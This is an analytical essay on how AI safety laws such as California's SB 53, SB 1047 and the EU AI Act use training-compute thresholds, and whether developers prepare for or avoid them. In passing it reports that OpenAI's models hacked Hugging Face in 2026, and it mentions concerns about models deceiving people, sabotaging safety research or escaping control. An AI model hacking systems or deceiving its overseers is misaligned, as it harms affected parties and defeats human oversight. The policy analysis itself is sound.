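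*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. One large company may train many of them, so the number of small firms affected could be much lower than the number of models.

Even a threshold of 10^26 protects small developers less as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the cost of such a run at $70 million in 2024 and cite research showing that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. A tenfold fall in price takes about 3.3 doublings:

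3.3 × 2.1 years ≈ 7 years

By 2031, then, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $7 million, which many startups could afford.

An earlier version of California's SB 1047 covered models that were either trained with at least 10^26 operations or expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. As the blogger thezvi reported in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the amended version replaced the performance test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. A cheaper run would be exempt however much compute it used. A model that matched the 2024 performance level with less compute would also be exempt, though it might be just as dangerous.

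A committee added SB 53's revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Because of that test, the legislature could lower the compute threshold tenfold and still spare smaller companies the heaviest duties, though more of them would have to publish release reports and report incidents. Protecting small firms is therefore a weaker reason for a high threshold in SB 53 than it was in Biden's order, which had no revenue test.

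### A number that developers can plan around

Developers calculate a training run's compute beforehand, so a developer that expects to cross a fixed threshold can hire security staff and arrange outside testing before training begins. California's legislators wanted to keep this advantage, so SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions, to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them.

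Karnofsky makes the same point about if-then commitments. A company that expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years can work backwards to the date when it needs the safeguards. Before Anthropic had any model that required the next level of safeguards in its policy, it said that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Anthropic wrote that policy itself, though, so the example is weak evidence of how companies respond to a duty they did not choose.

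Advance notice is also less useful when it comes late or the trigger is vague. South Korea's ministry published its draft threshold only four months before the final decree took effect. A developer can calculate whether a planned training run will reach 10^26 operations, but not whether officials will expect the model to have broad and serious effects.

A developer could also use the notice to plan a run that stops just below the threshold. Heim and Koessler think this would rarely be worthwhile, because cutting compute generally makes a model less capable. If they are wrong, a published threshold helps developers avoid the duty as much as prepare for it.

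## The case against a threshold no model has reached

Opponents disagree about what is wrong with these thresholds. Some think the dangers are too speculative to legislate about yet. Others object that a high threshold ignores harm from models people already use, or that a law should not depend on training compute at all.

### Legislating about a hypothetical danger

In August 2024, as SB 1047 neared its final votes, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, asked Scott Wiener to put the bill aside. She wrote in a letter that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons, while misinformation and discrimination were already a problem (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). She added that developers had no standardized tests to show whether a model could cause "critical harm", although the bill's liability rules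 depended on that question.

Eight days later, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress made the argument to Newsom in a letter quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy", and they feared "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit".

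Lofgren thought the bill could do economic damage even to companies it exempted. Small companies build products on open models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to use, because they cannot afford to train their own. She expected developers to stop publishing their models if they were liable for what strangers did with them. A startup far below the threshold would then lose the model it relied on. This is a good answer to the claim that a high threshold spares small firms, but it applies less to SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report safety information.

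In another letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) proposed guarding against chemical and biological weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. They thought SB 1047 would do little, since a model published in another state would reach California over the internet. The bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, but it could not have stopped a developer that did no business there.

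The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the number itself, asking on a podcast that summer what would happen if 10^26 operations were "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer", according to SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* His objection has merit because a threshold above every existing model applies only to models whose benefits nobody has seen, so lawmakers cannot weigh what people would lose from a delay. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research showed models above 10^26 to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the number as a rough way to identify the generation after GPT-4.

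But SB 1047 would have let a developer train the cancer model with any amount of compute and release it, unless the release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A model that understood biology well enough to cure cancer might also help someone design a pathogen, so exempting it from testing would make little sense. Biden's order or SB 53 would mostly have required its developer to tell the government or the public about it. The strength of Horowitz's complaint therefore depends on how long the duties would delay a release, which the threshold does not determine.

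SecurityWeek also quotes a letter in which Wiener defended the threshold to Horowitz's firm. He wrote that it exempted models already known, "based on current evidence", to be incapable of critical harm. On this view, the duty applied to no existing model because testers had already examined those models for highly hazardous abilities.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) disputed Lofgren's claim that the risks were hypothetical. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. To the objection that standards were missing, he replied that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published draft guidance the month before, and that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. Gandhi, writing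 for an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, added in *Setting the Record Straight* that many leading laboratories had already promised the White House to do the kind of testing the bill required.

Calling the risks "hypothetical" became harder to defend after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in 2026. Ro Khanna, one of the eight, now wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he told Mission Local caused the incident. Lofgren's point about tests has held up better, since SB 53 still sets no standard for them.

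### Looking at the wrong models

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether they relied on it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data.

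*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, similarly criticizes thresholds that few or no models meet, because models below them already state falsehoods, reproduce bias and produce toxic language. Cohere compares judging a model by its compute to judging electrical danger by wattage, without asking whether the power is going to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar one that summarizes hospital patients' notes, even if both took the same compute to train. However, Cohere grants that a threshold above existing models is "sensible" if the aim is to address future risks.

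Cohere also doubts that compute predicts capability. Among its examples, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion, and an 8-billion-parameter model called Aya 23 outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But these comparisons are of parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of text. By the usual formula, a small model trained on 15 trillion tokens can take more compute than a large one trained on 400 billion:

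6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

6 × (1.76 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^11) = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The larger models in these pairs were also older, so Cohere's examples are good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence that the most dangerous models at any one time are small.

Cohere's paper draws heavily on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research division, so the two are not independent. The essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her reason, that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". For instance, a developer can have a finished model reason in steps, or write several answers and keep the best, which may make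 the model more dangerous without adding training compute.

Heim and Koessler would accept much of this. They disagree with Hooker about how good a proxy has to be, because they want to use compute only to decide which models to test.

Lawmakers can also cover small, specialized models while keeping a high general threshold, as Biden's executive order did with a lower threshold for biological models. SB 1047 had no such lower threshold, so Newsom identified a real gap, but the legislature could have filled it by adding one clause.

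A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It has the same 10^26 threshold, no lower threshold for specialized models, and no test of how people use a model, so most of what he wrote about SB 1047 also applies to it. He may have changed his mind, or he may have cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered.

### Two complaints with opposite remedies

Newsom and the eight members of Congress all opposed SB 1047 but wanted different alternatives. The members wanted the state to wait for better evidence before imposing duties about catastrophes, which means less regulation now. Newsom and Cohere objected to what the threshold left out, and a law that applies to models already in use would address that objection.

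No threshold could satisfy both objections. If the legislature had lowered it to 10^25 in August 2024 and dropped the cost condition, SB 1047 would have covered Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, leaving out fewer of the models people were using. But developers would have needed audits and a way to shut down products that had never caused a catastrophe, and the members already thought the case for such rules was too weak.

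In the same letter, the members called the bill's concerns hypothetical and faulted it for largely ignoring deepfakes and misinformation. These positions are consistent if the members meant that California should act on deepfakes and wait on weapons. But a legislature can pass both kinds of law, as Wiener and Gandhi replied. Wiener listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects from election deepfakes to automated decisions. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced along with the veto that Newsom had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, so SB 1047 does not seem to have kept other AI bills from passing.

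Cohere worried that companies' safety teams might have to work on "hypothetical and un-evidenced risks" instead of bias or misinformation. A duty that applies to no model cannot take up much of those teams' time, unless developers prepare for it early.

Laws that apply to existing models often regulate how people use them, which can be more burdensome than a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required an impact assessment whenever an AI system made a decision that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or various other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

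Rules on use also come too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users are unlikely to notice. The blogger Zvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a developer has built an unsafe system, the state cannot enforce limits on how people use it, let alone on the system itself.

### Looking at the company

If training compute is the wrong measure, moving the threshold will not help. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence that it is the wrong measure is o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason before answering, rather than using far more training compute than it had for GPT-4, as many people had expected. The model did much better than other leading models at mathematics and programming. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many of them at both, and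 the bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in its compute total, but it counts every FLOP equally, and a FLOP spent on reasoning training may add much more capability than one spent on pre-training. Epoch AI warns that a future model could use a fraction of the threshold compute and still go well beyond the abilities lawmakers had in mind. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime bases a duty on the compute a model uses while answering, though the paper still recommends using training compute for a first screening.

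Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect training compute to get harder to count. When a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, somebody has to decide whether the repeated computation counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. A company might also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then train an equally powerful successor that stays below the threshold.

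Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the duties on the company than on the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending changes more slowly than model design, and legislators can follow it more easily. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later.

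Regulating the whole company would also cover dangers that do not come from any single large model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage safety systems. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each trained with less compute than the threshold.

An entity trigger would probably have applied to some companies immediately or soon after it was enacted. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies building the most advanced systems in 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. Their trigger would therefore have satisfied people who wanted a law that applies to today's developers, but not people who thought the danger was hypothetical.

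The trigger would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Such a company could spend less than a billion dollars by using distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest developers will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for the rest. They worry less that a large developer would split its spending among subsidiaries, because courts already know how to treat related companies as one and so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

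New York's legislature at first covered distilled models in the RAISE Act. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording.

Under SB 53's revenue test, a startup that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would escape the heavier duties, whereas a test based on research spending would cover it.

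### Looking at what the model can do

Lawmakers could also base the duty on the abilities that worry them rather than on compute or company size. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update the definition regularly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Cohere suggests covering models that score near the top of regularly updated tests, with separate rankings for different kinds of model.

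A duty defined by such a ranking would never be dormant, but it could lapse for a model that was still dangerous. For example, a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon would no longer count as frontier AI once its rivals were more than a year ahead, even if it could still give that help. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general tests. A fixed standard, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, would avoid both problems, but it would be dormant until a model met it.

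Any capability trigger depends on tests, so poor tests leave it unclear whether a developer has a duty at all. Under a compute trigger, the developer at least knows that it does. Lofgren's complaint about tests is therefore more serious here than it was for SB 1047. Test results also come too late to protect a model during training.

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary". They advise lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing what to measure, and to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize the use of compute, but write that nobody has yet devised a better trigger based on a property of the model.

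They also see a perverse incentive in capability triggers. If the law covered developers only after they found a dangerous ability, they would have a reason not to look, and the public relies mostly on developers' own tests. The law would therefore need another trigger to make developers test. Heim and Koessler use compute for that and treat capability thresholds as a supplement, but company size could also be the trigger.

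## Whether developers prepare for a duty that does not yet bind them

There is little evidence that AI safety laws change developers' behaviour before the laws bind them. If a law had this effect, developers would start writing safety frameworks, spending on security or testing for dangerous capabilities after legislators proposed it, and would not have done this work otherwise. Developers planning to pass the threshold would also do more than those far below it. But most of the companies SB 53 was aimed at had frameworks before Newsom signed it, and the one large security effort that a developer has described publicly seems to have had other causes.

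### The order of events

| Date | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | |
| October 2023 | | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its first framework; sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | EU governments approve the AI Act |
| September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
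| March 2025 | Twelve companies have frameworks, though xAI's is a draft | |
| July 2025 | | The European Commission publishes a code of practice for the AI Act |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3.0 | Newsom signs SB 53 a week later |
| December 2025 | Anthropic and xAI publish frameworks for SB 53 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy | |
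| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a framework for SB 53 and the EU code | |

Anthropic published its safety policy a month before Biden's executive order on AI. Google DeepMind was the third developer to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's latest version. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit and four more joined them later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had three policies to compare in August 2024, and its March 2025 edition listed twelve (METR, 2025).

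Newsom vetoed SB 1047 between those two editions, so a company writing a framework only to satisfy California could have stopped. The Seoul promise explains the increase better, because its signatories had agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

METR's December 2025 edition lists the same twelve companies as the March one. The legislature passed SB 53 and Newsom signed it between the two editions, yet by METR's count no new company published a framework. Most developers likely to meet the law's compute and revenue conditions were already on the list, which weakens this as evidence against the law.

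The list of developers with frameworks does not follow the compute threshold either. It includes Cohere and the coding startup Magic, neither of which is known to have trained a model anywhere near 10^26 FLOP. Nine of the twelve frameworks tie extra precautions to capability thresholds.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, is a useful case because the Korean government believed that no existing model met the conditions for its duties. Naver had a safety framework by March 2025, six months before the science ministry published its draft threshold, so the threshold can hardly have been the reason for it. METR found no capability thresholds in the framework and no measures against theft of a model's parameters.

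Some developers did not follow through on voluntary commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, lists six organizations that signed the Seoul commitments without publishing one, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. A law that covered companies like these could change what they do.

### A law that copied what companies already did

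*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes SB 53 as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments", which companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made. Wiener wanted to hold every large developer to the same rules, which is a good reason to make the commitments law. But codifying existing commitments makes the law's effect hard to measure, since a company that publishes a framework in 2026 may only be continuing what it did in 2024.

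Companies also influenced legislators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with international rules by the think tank CSIS, describes a "coevolution" in which the more demanding proposals failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic published a transparency framework as a recommendation to legislators while states were debating their bills.

Developers may therefore have adopted voluntary rules partly because they expected some regulation and hoped to shape it. The prospect of law could have had this effect before any bill existed, but the effect would not depend on where a legislature put its compute threshold. The dates are also consistent with developers responding to public pressure or to their own worries about their models.

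### What companies added for SB 53

When Newsom signed SB 53, outside analysts thought only a few models had passed its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, expected other major developers to pass it soon. Anthropic, Google and Meta may have been below the threshold at the time, so their behavior is the best test of whether SB 53 led anyone to prepare early.

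Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic treated itself as covered by the law, but outsiders do not know whether it had trained, or begun training, a model large enough for the law to apply. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that much of the plan "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

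Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September, a week before Newsom signed the bill. The timing is equally consistent with preparing for California's law and with preparing for the EU's code of practice, which the Commission had published in July. The update may also have been routine, since Google DeepMind had been revising its framework since 2024.

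The law's influence on xAI is easier to see. xAI (2025) dated its framework 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, stated that it complied with the law, and copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. Much of the rest was probably older, since the framework repeats, almost unchanged, a sentence about thresholds and procedures that METR quotes from xAI's previous version.

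xAI's framework allows a model to be released only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI had already trained two models past the threshold, so it was meeting a deadline rather than preparing for a duty that covered no existing model.

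OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators in California and the EU, on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect (OpenAI, 2026). Its older Preparedness Framework may have served as the required document until then. The new framework covers models that meet the legal definitions, including their compute thresholds, whereas the Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

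Some of the new document repeats the Preparedness Framework under different labels. The new document's second tier for chemical and biological weapons describes a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, in nearly the same words as the framework's "high" level.

But OpenAI also added two risk categories, harmful manipulation and loss of control, that were not among the three in its older framework. The EU's rules cover large-scale manipulation, and SB 53 covers models that escape their developers' control, so these additions are probably the best example of safety planning caused by the laws. They are the least developed parts of the document. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects that most of its tiers for loss of control may change substantially.

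OpenAI also describes a plan for detecting and investigating safety incidents and deciding which ones it must report, including those that SB 53 calls critical. This comes closer to preparation for a dormant duty. Mission Local quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, as saying it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the conditions for an incident report when the legislature passed the law. A company still needs to decide who will investigate an incident before one happens. OpenAI does not say when it adopted the plan, so the law may not have been the reason for it.

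The EU's code of practice relies less on developers anticipating future duties. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one beyond any the model has reached, so they must already consider capabilities the model does not yet have. Under a compute threshold alone, a developer can put off that work until it plans a large enough training run.

### Security and testing

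Outsiders have little evidence on whether the laws increased spending on security. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, seven experts graded nine developers. The index does not cover investment in protecting model parameters because companies rarely disclose it.

OpenAI has said more than most developers about its precautions. Fortune (2026) reports that stronger security for training and evaluating models took "substantial engineering work" and, by the company's account, brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also paused some internal work on a model called Astra until it had better controls. The pause came after its models hacked Hugging Face and the company concluded that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, which crossed a threshold in OpenAI's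 policy.

If OpenAI's description of the cost is fair, this is good evidence that a developer will spend money when a condition is met. But OpenAI had written the condition voluntarily, and it concerned what the model could do. The number of operations used to train Astra seems to have played no part.

Developers have also agreed to government testing that no statute required. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did.

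Developers have left large gaps in the areas of testing that SB 53 does touch on, such as internal use and outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and that OpenAI had completed those tests only after a period of broad internal use. It also found that no company had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people do something dangerous, and that almost none had independent experts review its safety evaluations, though SB 53 requires neither the trials nor the reviews.

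### Promises that companies weakened

Developers prepared the documents regulators wanted. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Over roughly the same period, the first four weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached dangerous levels.

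Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI kept the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. The institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as showing that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

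The institute and its reviewers are not neutral. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53. But anyone can check the main finding by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

SB 53 may even have given developers a reason to promise less. A promise to pause becomes enforceable once it appears in a framework published under the law, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving it out. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy separate from the document they wrote to comply with the law.

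The dates only partly support this explanation. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, but OpenAI had loosened its own in April 2025, before the legislature passed the bill. Competition is the simpler explanation, and several of the companies mention it in their policies.

In December 2025 Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". The law does roughly that and little more. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

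### Whether companies comply now that the duty binds them

How well developers comply with laws in force gives some indication of how much they will prepare for a dormant one, though complying and preparing are different. If they neglect a duty that carries fines, they are unlikely to work hard on one that does not yet apply.

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The remark is striking because she chaired the committee that had examined the bill, though she was describing a lack of information rather than accusing a company. Compliance is hard to judge partly because the law lets each company write its own rules. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out such laws, still treated how detailed a framework should be as an open question.

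The most specific accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises. Its first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have led OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate by itself for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and admitted it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. California's Attorney General would not say whether the state was investigating.

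The second complaint, in September, concerned risk tiers. OpenAI's new framework describes tiers in four categories, but the reports it published with a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra mentioned none. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project also said OpenAI had evaluated these models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. Loss of control is one of the two categories OpenAI had added when it wrote its document for regulators.

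OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers without publishing them, and it promises in the framework to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But SB 53 requires the release report to summarize catastrophic risk assessments, and the Astra report did not make clear how OpenAI had rated the risk of losing control of Astra.

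The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws the broader conclusion from cases like these that companies tend to set aside a safety commitment when it conflicts with releasing a model. The group exists to find such failures, so it would notice them more readily than commitments that companies kept. Still, a complaint can now lead to a fine if a large developer has broken its framework, whereas a developer that broke its voluntary policy in 2024 risked embarrassment.

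### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984 a British government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers grow human embryos for no more than 14 days after fertilization. No laboratory could then keep an embryo alive for nearly that long, so the limit hardly restricted researchers, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

In 2016 two teams grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days, ending the experiments before the 14-day limit. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped its ban on longer experiments and let review committees consider them case by case.

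The 2016 teams obeyed a rule written three decades earlier as soon as it constrained them, which is encouraging for people who want to legislate early. But the society then loosened its guidelines once the limit blocked experiments that scientists could do, much as AI developers weakened their promises to pause as models became more capable.

However, the embryo rule only required researchers to stop at fourteen days, and stopping takes no preparation. A developer that comes under SB 53 or the Korean law has to write plans and assess risks, which can take months. An embryo also reaches about the same stage of growth at fourteen days in any laboratory and any decade, while developers can train a more capable model with 10^26 FLOP each year. Embryo researchers also had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

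## Whether developers keep training runs just under the threshold

The further a planned training run exceeds a compute threshold, the more the developer would have to cut it to stay under. No published study seems to have checked whether developers make such cuts to avoid a threshold, and no developer seems to have admitted to it. Public estimates of training compute show no cluster of models just below 10^26 FLOP, but the estimates are too few and too uncertain to rule one out.

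### What a developer loses by stopping short

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and cuts it to exactly 10^26, which SB 53 does not cover. The model will be somewhat weaker than planned. But algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, so the developer can eventually get the planned capability from the smaller run. If efficiency triples every year, the wait is:

log(1.3) ÷ log(3) = 0.24 years, or about three months

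A developer planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would wait much longer:

log(10) ÷ log(3) = 2.1 years

These figures understate the disadvantage of waiting, because competitors benefit from the same efficiency gains. After three months the developer has the model it originally wanted, but a rival that ignored the threshold may have a better one.

Even a three-month delay would probably cost a company more than complying with its duties under SB 53. The heavier duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $125 million a quarter. If a weaker model reduced sales by 2 percent for one quarter, a company at that threshold would lose $2.5 million, which is more than the law's maximum penalty and enough to pay several people to write safety documents for a year. The company would also save about $21 million in chip rental at Heim and Koessler's prices, but it presumably expected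 to earn more than that from the extra training.

A company that has already trained a frontier model gains even less by keeping its next model under the threshold, because it would avoid only the release report and mandatory incident reports for that model.

The EU's threshold gives small developers a stronger reason to stop short. At the same prices, the chips for a run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $9 million. A developer that crosses the threshold must test the model, reduce its risks and secure it, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the model is free and open-source, the developer also loses an exemption from several documentation duties. A small company could easily spend more on compliance than on the 3 × 10^24 FLOP above the threshold. But the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so a developer that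 stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP may still have to comply.

### Which computation counts

A developer near the threshold may also be able to lower its official compute total without training any less. SB 53's total includes compute from the original training run and from later changes to the model, according to the text in AGORA's archive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a broader rule for the EU, under which providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

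| Use of compute | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses | Probably counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded samples |
| Training the stronger model used for distillation | Not mentioned | Does not count |
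| Safety tests and failed experiments | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Answering users after release | Not mentioned | Does not count |

Under the EU's rules, a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. But it does not have to count the compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible. A developer could lower its total by publishing its data, though this would also give the data to its competitors.

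Measurement leaves some room too. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. For 10,000 H100 chips running for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak, the total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2.59 million seconds = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

At 38 percent, the total is 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold. An honest provider could arrive at either figure, but a provider that wanted to avoid the duty would prefer the lower one.

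Both sets of rules also have a gap when two companies work on the same model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model under SB 53, but read literally, the law treats neither company as a frontier developer, because it defines one as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold.

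In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A second company could therefore raise a model's training compute from 9 × 10^24 to 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming its provider. The Commission could still designate the model, and a court might disregard such an arrangement between related companies.

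### More capability from the same total

Techniques that save compute are harder to deal with than accounting tricks, because the developer's compute total is accurate but a poorer guide to what the model can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much compute several of these techniques save. California's SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines came later and have closed some of the gaps the paper identified.

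Biden's executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning compute counted toward its threshold, and SB 1047 would have counted it only if the starting model was already above the threshold. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned it heavily without being covered by the bill. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute, roughly the point at which they calculated that it would produce a detectable improvement. SB 53 counts all fine-tuning compute.

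Developers could still stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to about ten, so a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP. That estimate looks high. It rests partly on comparisons of model size, and a model a tenth as large does not necessarily take a tenth of the compute to train. In the one set of experiments they plot, the best distilled models saved 60 percent of the compute, a factor of 2.5. They acknowledge that researchers did not design most of the experiments to measure savings.

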